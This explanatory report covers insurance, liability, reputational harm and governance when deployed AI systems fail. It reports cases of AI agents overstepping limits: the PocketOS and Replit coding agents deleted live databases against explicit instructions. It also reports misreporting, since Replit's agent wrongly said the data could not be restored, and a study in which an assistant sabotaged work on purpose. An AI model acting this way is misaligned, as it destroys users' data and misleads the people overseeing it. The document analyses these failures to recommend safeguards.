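Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and another applies to completed products and work. All are optional, so two businesses with otherwise identical policies may have different protection.

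The exclusions define generative AI by its ability to create content or responses. The lender's model only scores applications, so it probably falls outside them, but a chatbot that explains the rejections would fall inside. An insurer could also read the words "arise from" broadly. If an electrician follows wiring instructions from a chatbot and the house burns down, the insurer could argue that the fire arose from generative AI, even though a qualified person did the work and should have noticed the mistake.

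Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Such an exclusion could remove the lender's cover for its loan model and the retailer's cover for a shareholder lawsuit over an AI sales forecast. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its own.

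Insurers decide customer by customer whether to exclude AI, so it is hard to know how many policies now do. A deployer should read the endorsements at the back of its policy each year, because an insurer can add an exclusion there at renewal without changing the main text.

### Policies written for AI failures

A few insurers sell cover for the errors that others exclude. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in April 2025. This kind of cover usually pays when performance falls below a level agreed in advance. According to the *Financial Times*, Armilla's policy might pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, but a single wrong answer would not be enough.

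The lender should be careful with a trigger like this. Its model is wrong in 5% of the rejections it recommends. If the insurer accepts 5% as normal, the policy pays nothing for the 60 errors the lender already expects each week. If the rate rose to 8%, there would be 96 errors a week, or 36 more. The lender's reviewers catch about a fifth of errors, so around 29 of the extra 36 would stand, costing applicants roughly $58,000 a week. The policy could cover the lender's liability for those extra errors if somebody measured the change.

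Covering a sudden deterioration in the system's performance, but not its regular errors, makes sense for both the insurer and the lender. Regular errors are a running cost, and the lender would pay slightly more to insure them than it expected to get back. A sudden deterioration is uncertain, which makes it suitable for insurance. But a lender that bought the policy because its old one excluded AI might be surprised that most of its wrong rejections were still uninsured.

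Buyers also need to check the policy's limit and whether legal costs count towards it. If they do, $300,000 of lawyers' fees would leave $700,000 of a $1 million limit for claimants. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems that the buyer knew about beforehand, so an internal email complaining about the model's mistakes could become important evidence in a dispute with the insurer.

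Sellers of AI insurance have an interest in convincing businesses that their ordinary policies are inadequate. Clyde & Co, a law firm that advises insurers, suggests that separate AI policies or AI-specific endorsements can help manage the risk. It may be right, but a business whose existing policy already covers AI errors would be paying twice for the same cover.

### When one model fails everywhere

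Insurance works best when losses are independent. If one house burns down, the premiums from thousands of others pay to rebuild it. Losses from AI may not be independent, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model.

An insurer might cover 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million (these figures are also invented). On average, the insurer pays $10 million a year. If the lenders use unrelated models that fail independently, there is less than a 0.2% chance that claims exceed $20 million in a year. But if they all use one model with a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

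| | Unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer keeps available | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of keeping it available, at 5% a year | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium per lender, before other costs | $11,000 | $60,000 |

The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and its investors expect a return on it. Few lenders would pay $60,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $10,000. A large insurer could charge less by using the same reserves to back unrelated risks such as storms, but it would still have to limit how much it could lose through one model.

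Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI agents, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from one developer's mistake. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard this risk is to insure.

A single fault in ordinary software can spread quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. That failure was obvious within hours, but Clyde & Co point out that a defect in an AI model may stay hidden until losses have appeared across many businesses. For example, a lending model that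 started rejecting the wrong people might run for months before anybody noticed.

A shared fault can also cause a dispute over how many events occurred, because many policies apply limits and deductibles per event. Suppose the lender's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event. If each of the 750 wrong rejections is a separate event, each $2,000 claim falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the faulty model counts as one event, the claims total $1.5 million and the insurer pays the full $1 million limit.

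For larger claims, the same wording has the opposite effect. If a diagnostic tool injures ten patients and each has an $800,000 claim, the insurer would pay $7.5 million for ten separate events but only $1 million for a single event. The insurer and the policyholder can agree much more easily on what counts as an event before either knows which definition will cost it less.

Insurers could reduce the danger by limiting how many users of any one model they cover. To do that, they would have to know which model each customer's software uses. Customers may not know this themselves, particularly if their suppliers can switch models without telling them.

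## Who loses reputation when an AI fails

Insurance and contracts can't restore a company's reputation with its customers after an AI system fails, though they can cover financial losses. An indemnity might oblige the developer to repay the lender's settlement, and some insurance policies pay for public relations advice after a crisis.

Reputational damage, unlike legal liability, has no fixed total to divide. If an arbitrator finds the developer 60% at fault, the lender's share is 40%. But the public can stop trusting both companies completely, or blame only the lender because few people have heard of the developer. People also tend to make up their minds within days, long before an arbitrator rules.

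The best-known company involved may lose reputation even if another company made the decision. Apple launched a credit card with Goldman Sachs in August 2019, and customers soon complained that it gave women lower credit limits than men whose finances were no better. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, but the card had Apple's name on it. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) uses the episode as an example of an algorithm damaging a brand. New York's financial regulator reported that it had found no violation of fair lending law, but not until March 2021, more than a year after the accusation.

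### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

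Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong. In October the department published a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the team had used a tool licensed by the department and based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The headlines were about Deloitte and rarely mentioned OpenAI. That seems fair, because clients pay a consulting firm partly to check its work.

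The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. Senator Barbara Pocock wanted Deloitte to return the whole fee, and Senator Deborah O'Neill said the firm had "a human intelligence problem". Deloitte told the Associated Press it had resolved the matter with its client, and did not answer when asked whether AI had caused the errors.

The refund was tiny for a firm of Deloitte's size, and the episode didn't make it more cautious about AI in general. In the same week, it announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 staff. But the next mistake attracted more attention because of the first. In November, a Canadian news site, The Independent, found false citations in a health staffing plan for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. News reports connected the two cases. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it had used AI only to support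 a small number of citations.

### When the developer takes the damage

Deloitte was the deployer, but in July 2025 the headlines named a developer, Replit, after its coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and had told it to change nothing. He described the deletion in public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable, promised a refund and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

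The headline about the PocketOS deletion likewise named Anthropic's model and left out PocketOS. In both cases the deployer was also the victim and told the story first, as a disappointed customer. A rejected loan applicant would instead blame the lender, because she has dealt only with the lender and may not know that a developer exists. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a failure damages the developer's reputation most when it hurts the developer's own customers, and the deployer's most when it hurts other people.

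### Do people forgive a machine more readily?

Before chatbots became common, there was good evidence that a harmful mistake damaged a company's reputation less when an algorithm made it than when a person did. Srinivasan and Abi ran eight main experiments in which a company had made a harmful mistake, and varied whether an algorithm or a person was responsible. In one, 157 people read about a retailer whose charity advertisement had called the coronavirus a "Chinese virus". They could donate some of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. On average, they gave 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

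Most of the other experiments measured attitudes towards the brand. Higher scores in the table are more favourable.

| What went wrong | Algorithm's error | Person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Cars had faulty cruise control | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| An investment firm lost clients' money | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same, but the algorithm was called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter showed offensive posts, and the algorithm used machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 |
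| A university misused applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| A university misjudged applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| A fashion retailer's stylist chose unsuitable clothes after interacting with customers | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The advantage is fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first row and a third in the second. It disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, learned from data or interacted with customers, and it reversed when the task was subjective. Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that an algorithm that appeared more human also seemed more capable of intending and acting, so people held it more responsible.

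Most current AI systems meet at least one of these conditions. The hypothetical lender's model learned from data, and a customer service chatbot often has a name and talks with customers. A company that deploys either should probably not expect gentler treatment than if an employee had made the mistake.

A company also can't rely on forgiveness when its algorithm discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that described a technology company that hired almost no women because of biased screening. In one experiment with about 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 73 when a human resources specialist was, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. In a larger British sample, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

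Outrage at the company followed a different pattern. In another experiment, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm than at one that did not (24 against 11). Afterwards the scores were 65 and 60, no longer a statistically significant difference, though asking participants about their outrage beforehand may have affected their second answer. When participants in a further experiment compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. So people may be less angry about discrimination by an algorithm, but not much less angry at the company that chose to use it.

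People's outrage at a discriminating algorithm also depended on its developer's reputation. They were as outraged as they were at a human who discriminated if the developer was known for treating women badly, but much less outraged if it was known for treating women well. A lender that buys a model may therefore be judged partly by its developer's reputation.

Even the basic finding is uncertain. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report that people in four studies (N = 1,252) attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both sets of experiments, so this isn't a disagreement between rival research groups.

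Newer research suggests that people now spread the blame widely. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about misbehaving AI systems often blamed the user, for instance for writing poor prompts or not switching to another model. Others blamed the programmer or developer. The study did not compare an AI system's error with an employee's at the same company, so it can't show whether the old advantage still applies to chatbots and agents.

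### Failures that damage other companies

A company can also lose trust because of a system it has never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was about 0.35 standard deviations in this experiment and in two similar ones, including one with technology workers.

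This seems to be because people think algorithms are all alike. The difference disappeared when participants learned that different contractors had built the states' systems and that the systems had little in common. In another experiment, a scandal also spread more from one algorithm to another than from one brand to another.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) partly confirms this for chatbots. Participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. In the first study, a chatbot's misconduct damaged opinions of chatbot assistants about as much as a human's damaged opinions of human assistants. In the second, which gave the assistant a name, an AI's misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general, but a human's did not make them think worse of humans in general. This is only a partial test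 because the studies described deliberate sabotage rather than an ordinary mistake.

If the effect holds outside experiments, a careful lender loses some reputation when a careless competitor's AI fails. It has no contract with that competitor and probably no legal claim against it. The lender can explain how its own model differs, but that will persuade people only if it has test results to show.

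### Choosing a public response

A company whose AI system has failed can blame the tool, blame an employee or accept responsibility, and it can also offer compensation.

Blaming the tool looks like a weak way for a company to protect its reputation. The evidence that it works mainly concerns simple algorithms, and the excuse invites people to ask who chose the tool. Air Canada's attempt to distance itself from its chatbot is still the best-known fact about a dispute worth a few hundred dollars. The excuse may also make customers doubt a company's other AI systems if they think all such systems are alike.

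Blaming an employee may be more persuasive than blaming the AI system, which makes it tempting. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. In each, a bank's two-member loan team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member had caused it. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations) when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The results are consistent with how some mock jurors shifted an AI system's fault onto its user.

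Nyilasy and colleagues did not ask what people think of a bank that publicly blames an employee. Such a bank takes a considerable risk because the employee can reply. If the invented lender blamed a reviewer, she could tell a journalist that she was given six minutes for a check that takes fifteen.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That explanation raised the question of why one person could make such a change without review. When Grok praised Hitler two months later, xAI apologised and described the technical cause.

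Accepting responsibility works better if the company explains what happened. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants generally preferred an explanation, but for biased answers they preferred empathy. No apology was clearly best when the chatbot had made something up, and participants said this error was the most likely to make them stop using it. Participants also distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. The study tested apologies from the chatbot itself, so a statement from a chief executive might have a different effect.

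The company also has to decide what kind of supervision to promise after a failure. After the cruise control defect, Srinivasan and Abi found that people thought better of the carmaker if it promised more technological supervision of its algorithm (4.71) than if it promised more human supervision (4.13). They advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error. Yet Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer errors from an algorithm when a person made the final decision, and in that case one system's failure no longer counted against another. Both may be right, because the first result concerns the company that failed and the second a different organisation. A lender should still choose the kind of supervision that catches more errors and describe it accurately, since a false promise of human review would cause a second scandal.

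The best evidence on compensation comes from outside AI. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Halperin, Ho, List and Muir tested emails to about 1.5 million Uber passengers whose trips had taken much longer than the app had estimated. An apology alone had little effect on later spending, and repeated apologies could make matters worse. A $5 coupon increased spending. A late ride is a much smaller harm than a refused loan, but the result is a reason not to rely on apologies that cost the company nothing.

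Lawyers often advise against apologising in case a court treats it as an admission. The risk depends on the jurisdiction and the wording. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. British Columbia protects even an apology that admits fault. California's narrower rule protects expressions of sympathy after an accident but not statements of fault, and a wrongly refused loan isn't an accident. Many liability policies also forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so the lender should call its insurer before it publishes anything.

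Evidence from medicine on whether openness leads to more claims is mixed. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell by about a third after the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation, but the study had no comparison group. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that American laws protecting doctors' apologies did not generally reduce lawsuits. The Michigan hospitals offered money and an explanation as well as regret, which may explain some of the difference.

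Before the lender can compensate the people it harmed, it has to find them. Suppose it rechecks ten weeks of rejections that no reviewer had properly examined. That is 7,200 files, of which about 360 are wrong. At 15 minutes each and $50 an hour, the recheck costs $90,000. If it finds half of the errors, the lender pays 180 applicants $2,000 each, or $360,000. About 180 others would still be wrongly rejected, so the lender shouldn't announce that it has compensated everyone. It could invite all 7,200 applicants to send new evidence or ask for another review.

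## Running the system: owners, limits, records and response

The lender would have far fewer files to recheck if somebody had been looking for wrong rejections all along. It has to give that job to a particular person, along with the means to do it. Splitting liability 60/40 with the developer or buying insurance doesn't make anyone at the lender responsible for finding those errors.

### One owner for each system

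IT runs the software for the lender's model, the lending team sets the threshold for rejection, purchasing negotiated the contract and customer service hears the complaints. If complaints rise after an update, each department can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem.

The system therefore needs one owner, a manager who answers for what it does. The head of lending is a good choice if she can change the threshold, hire reviewers and switch the model off. The head of IT can probably only switch it off, so as owner he would answer for many errors he could not prevent.

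Each decision needs an owner too, because one system can inform several decisions. If the lender also used the model's score to set interest rates, a different manager might own that decision, and both managers would have to agree on any change to the model.

The owner shouldn't be the only person who checks the system, particularly if her bonus depends on how many loans it processes. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not also be the only one to approve and audit it. He is writing about AI agents, but the principle also applies to managers.

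### Measure 8.1 and its four responsibilities

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI keeps these roles apart at companies that develop the most powerful models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Measure 8.1 asks developers that sign it to assign four responsibilities:

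- Risk ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs with the executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking how they manage the risks. An executive who doesn't run that work should do this, such as a chief risk officer.
- Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, usually through a committee of the board.
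- Risk assurance means giving the board an independent opinion on whether the process is adequate. Internal or external auditors can provide it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's measure on allocating risk responsibility using its wording, its purpose and the practice of other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist for developers. It also covers Measure 8.2, which requires that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources matter because a manager who owns a risk but has no budget to reduce it is a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

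The code doesn't cover the lender, but the lender could copy the arrangement. The head of lending would own the model's risks, the chief risk officer would monitor them, a board committee would oversee both and an auditor would test the results. Dividing the work among four parties could bring back the problem of many hands, so the lender should make clear that the head of lending answers for the model's errors and the others answer for their checks. A lender with 20 employees may not have enough managers for all four roles, but it could combine some of them and pay an outside auditor for a few days a year.

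### Personal accountability in UK finance

British financial regulation goes further and attaches consequences to a named person. Under the senior managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, regulators approve the most senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The Rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also prescribes responsibilities that banks and credit unions have to allocate.

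If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that part of the business. It first has to show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A head of lending who accepts a developer's test results without checking them would be taking a risk similar to the one Carlos Abarca took as chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

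The regime has the advantage of reaching managers who could have changed the system, instead of the employee nearest to the error. But a fine doesn't compensate anyone, and the regime applies only if the firm has broken a requirement. A firm whose model is wrong in 5% of its recommended rejections may not have broken any.

It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps for a system that even its developer can't fully explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. That month the FCA also launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance in the long term. Among other questions, it covered whether existing accountability rules would still work as AI systems act more independently. Examples would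 probably help managers more than another general principle. The FCA could say, for instance, whether a manager who tests a weekly sample of decisions and acts on the results has done enough.

### What the PocketOS agent could reach

An owner also has to decide what the system may do. DeBardeleben would base the limits on how much harm an action could cause, how uncertain it is, how easily someone could undo it and how likely anyone is to notice a failure. By this standard, an agent that only summarises logs needs few limits, while one that can delete live data needs strict ones.

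PocketOS's coding agent was under written rules not to run destructive commands, but nothing enforced them when it deleted the company's database on 24 April 2026. The agent used an access token, which works like a password for software. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know it could also delete data, and says PocketOS would never have stored the token in a file if the company had known.

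Crane wrote that customers of Railway, the hosting company, had no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway's website made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a token can reach, not what it can do there. If PocketOS's domains and database belonged to the same project, a narrower token might still have allowed the deletion.

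Crane also blamed Cursor, the agent's maker, for advertising guardrails that hadn't worked. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no answer from either. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) points to PocketOS's own setup, which didn't require a person to approve irreversible commands. Many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News thought Crane had taken too little of the blame.

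The table shows five safeguards that could have prevented the deletion or limited the damage.

| Safeguard | Who could have added it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent would have had no way to delete the data |
| A token that could only change domains | Railway | The command would have failed |
| A person's approval for irreversible commands | PocketOS or Cursor | Someone might have noticed the mistake |
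| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Railway | PocketOS could have cancelled it |
| A recent backup with another company | PocketOS | PocketOS could have restored its data itself |

The approval would have to come through a channel the agent couldn't use. Several Hacker News commenters pointed out that an agent would probably answer yes to an "Are you sure?" message.

The delay was probably the cheapest way to prevent most of the harm, and Railway has since added it to the command that the agent used. The delay protects all of Railway's customers, including those who make the same mistake without AI. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer describes accidentally deleting a live database on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletion by this command is immediate and permanent. PocketOS still needed its own backup, because a delay at Railway would not protect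 its data if Railway itself failed.

Much of the disruption seems to have come from the wait for the data to be restored. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on the social network X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Railway had off-site copies all along and needed only half an hour to restore them, though its website made the backups look unavailable. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Neither he nor Railway mentions compensating the firms.

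### Who may stop the system

Any of the lender's reviewers should be able to pause the model's rejections, but restarting them should require agreement from both the owner and someone outside her team. A mistaken restart repeats the harm, which is worse than the few days' delay from an unnecessary pause.

Stopping the model would add 720 applicants a week to the queue, because the four reviewers can properly check only 480 held rejections in that time. A reviewer who expects her managers to blame her for that queue may delay the stop. The lender should therefore decide in advance what it will offer people in the queue, and set the number of errors at which the model must stop, so that the decision doesn't depend on a reviewer's willingness to risk blame.

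Suppose the lender rechecks a random 100 of its rejections each week. At 15 minutes a file and $50 an hour, this costs $1,250 a week (all of the lender's figures are invented). About four of the 100 will be wrong, and the recheck will find two of them if it catches half. If the lender stops the model whenever it finds six or more wrong rejections in a week, it will have a false alarm roughly once every 60 weeks. If an update tripled the model's errors, the lender would have about a 59% chance of stopping the model in the first week and an 83% chance of stopping it by the end of the second.

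### The cost of finding out late

Without such a sample, the lender might learn about its errors only from complaints. If nobody noticed for five weeks, 48 standing errors a week would add up to 240 wrong rejections and cost applicants $480,000.

Noticing a problem earlier helps only if the lender acts on it. For example, hiring the six extra reviewers four weeks sooner would spare 72 applicants a total of $144,000. Holding all rejections until someone had properly checked them would spare more, but applicants would have to wait.

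Delay also makes each error harder to correct. If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant and tells her so in the first week, she may not have borrowed elsewhere yet, and the lender can still give her the loan. By the fifth week she has probably signed for a more expensive loan from another lender.

### Records that outlast the people involved

For each decision, the lender should record the model's version, the threshold, the applicant's data, the recommendation, the reviewer's name, the documents the reviewer opened and the reason given to the applicant. For each change to the system, the lender should record what changed and who approved it.

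Version records can reduce the number of files that a lender has to recheck after a fault. If they show that the fault began with a version that ran for only two of the last ten weeks, the lender has 1,440 unexamined files to recheck instead of 7,200, and the cost falls from $90,000 to $18,000.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for deployers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring from December 2027. They must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the regulator. After a serious incident, they must tell the developer immediately, and then the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the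 governance rules in EU financial law.

Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue, which in England is generally six years for contract and negligence claims. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The lender can keep its version history and approvals for years because they contain little personal data. It can use the time limit for claims to justify keeping the applications for longer than six months.

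The duty to suspend also may not cover a model that makes scattered mistakes about ordinary applicants, because this doesn't necessarily endanger a fundamental right, as discrimination does. The lender would still need its own rule for when to stop the model.

An agent's account of its own actions can't replace a log. When Crane asked PocketOS's agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, and many people treated this as an explanation. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* warns that such a confession may have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends relying on session logs. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but the warning seems right. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it told him he couldn't restore the data, but Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried anyway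 and got it back.

### The response, in order

A company should rehearse its response before a failure. If PocketOS had practised restoring its database, it would have discovered that its latest usable backup was three months old. As a drill, the lender could tell one reviewer that the model has started rejecting everyone whose employer recently changed its name, then time how long it takes to stop the rejections going out.

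In a real failure, the steps come in this order:

1. Stop the system. The lender holds every rejection that it hasn't sent yet. A company whose agent has gone wrong should also cancel the agent's tokens, because processes that the agent started may still be using them.
2. Preserve the evidence. Someone copies the logs, the settings and the model version before anyone starts fixing things, because reinstalling the software could erase the only record of the fault. Staff also have to keep their messages.
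3. Tell the people affected. They can often limit their own losses, for example by putting off signing for a more expensive loan. The lender should also notify its insurer, the developer and any regulator that has to know. Losing personal data can count as a breach under EU and UK law, and a company may have to report one within 72 hours of discovering it.
4. Repair the damage. The lender makes new decisions on the affected applications and corrects the fault that caused the errors.
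5. Compensate people for what the repair can't undo. The lender shouldn't make applicants wait while it argues with the developer about who pays in the end.
6. Reassign responsibilities. If the owner had no power to stop the model, the lender should give her that power or choose another owner. If nobody had been checking access tokens, someone has to take on the job.

The third step comes before repair because repairs can take weeks. Legal reporting duties don't cover everyone who should be told. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies may not have to report future incidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, although that one was reportable.

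ServiceNow suggests a good test of the last step. About a month later, the company should be able to show that the same behaviour by the system would now fail.

### Candid reviews and lawsuits

After a failure, engineers often hold a "blameless" review, in which people describe what they did without fear of punishment. ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* uses the term for an interview in which Crane went through the deletion. These reviews depend on people admitting mistakes, but a claimant can use those admissions. Crane wrote in his post that he created the token and that PocketOS stored it without knowing what it could do. A rental firm suing PocketOS for negligence would probably start with that passage. Similarly, a reviewer who writes that six minutes was never enough usefully warns her employer but also gives rejected applicants evidence.

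Courts can still order companies to disclose incident reports that were sent through their lawyers, which companies sometimes do to keep them confidential. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railway worker killed in a collision asked for the railway's internal report on the accident. The report was labelled as being for the board's solicitor, but the House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over because preventing further accidents had been an equally important purpose. In 2020 a US court made Capital One disclose a consultant's report on a data breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

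It is better to write two documents. The first is a factual account for the people running the system, and the lender should expect a claimant to see it. The second is legal advice about who might be liable, which lawyers prepare separately and which usually stays confidential. Staff writing the factual account should record what they saw and did, such as "I had six minutes", and leave out legal conclusions such as "we were negligent", which a reviewer isn't in a position to draw. The lender can also promise not to discipline anyone for honestly reporting a mistake, as long as the promise doesn't cover deliberately false records.

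A good factual account can also help the company. Brinsa thinks companies that can reconstruct an agent's instructions and authority will be in a much stronger position than those that can say only that the model behaved unexpectedly. A lender that reviewed a sample of its decisions every week and acted on the results will want to show a court those records.

The law removes some of the remaining risk. US federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later safety improvement as proof of negligence, so a company like Railway can add a delay without creating evidence of its own fault. Claimants also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages case, and hospitals can send certain safety reports to specialist organisations in confidence. AI incidents have no general protection of this kind. If legislators create one, it should cover the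 analysis but not the logs and other underlying facts, since a claimant often needs them to find out why a system rejected her.
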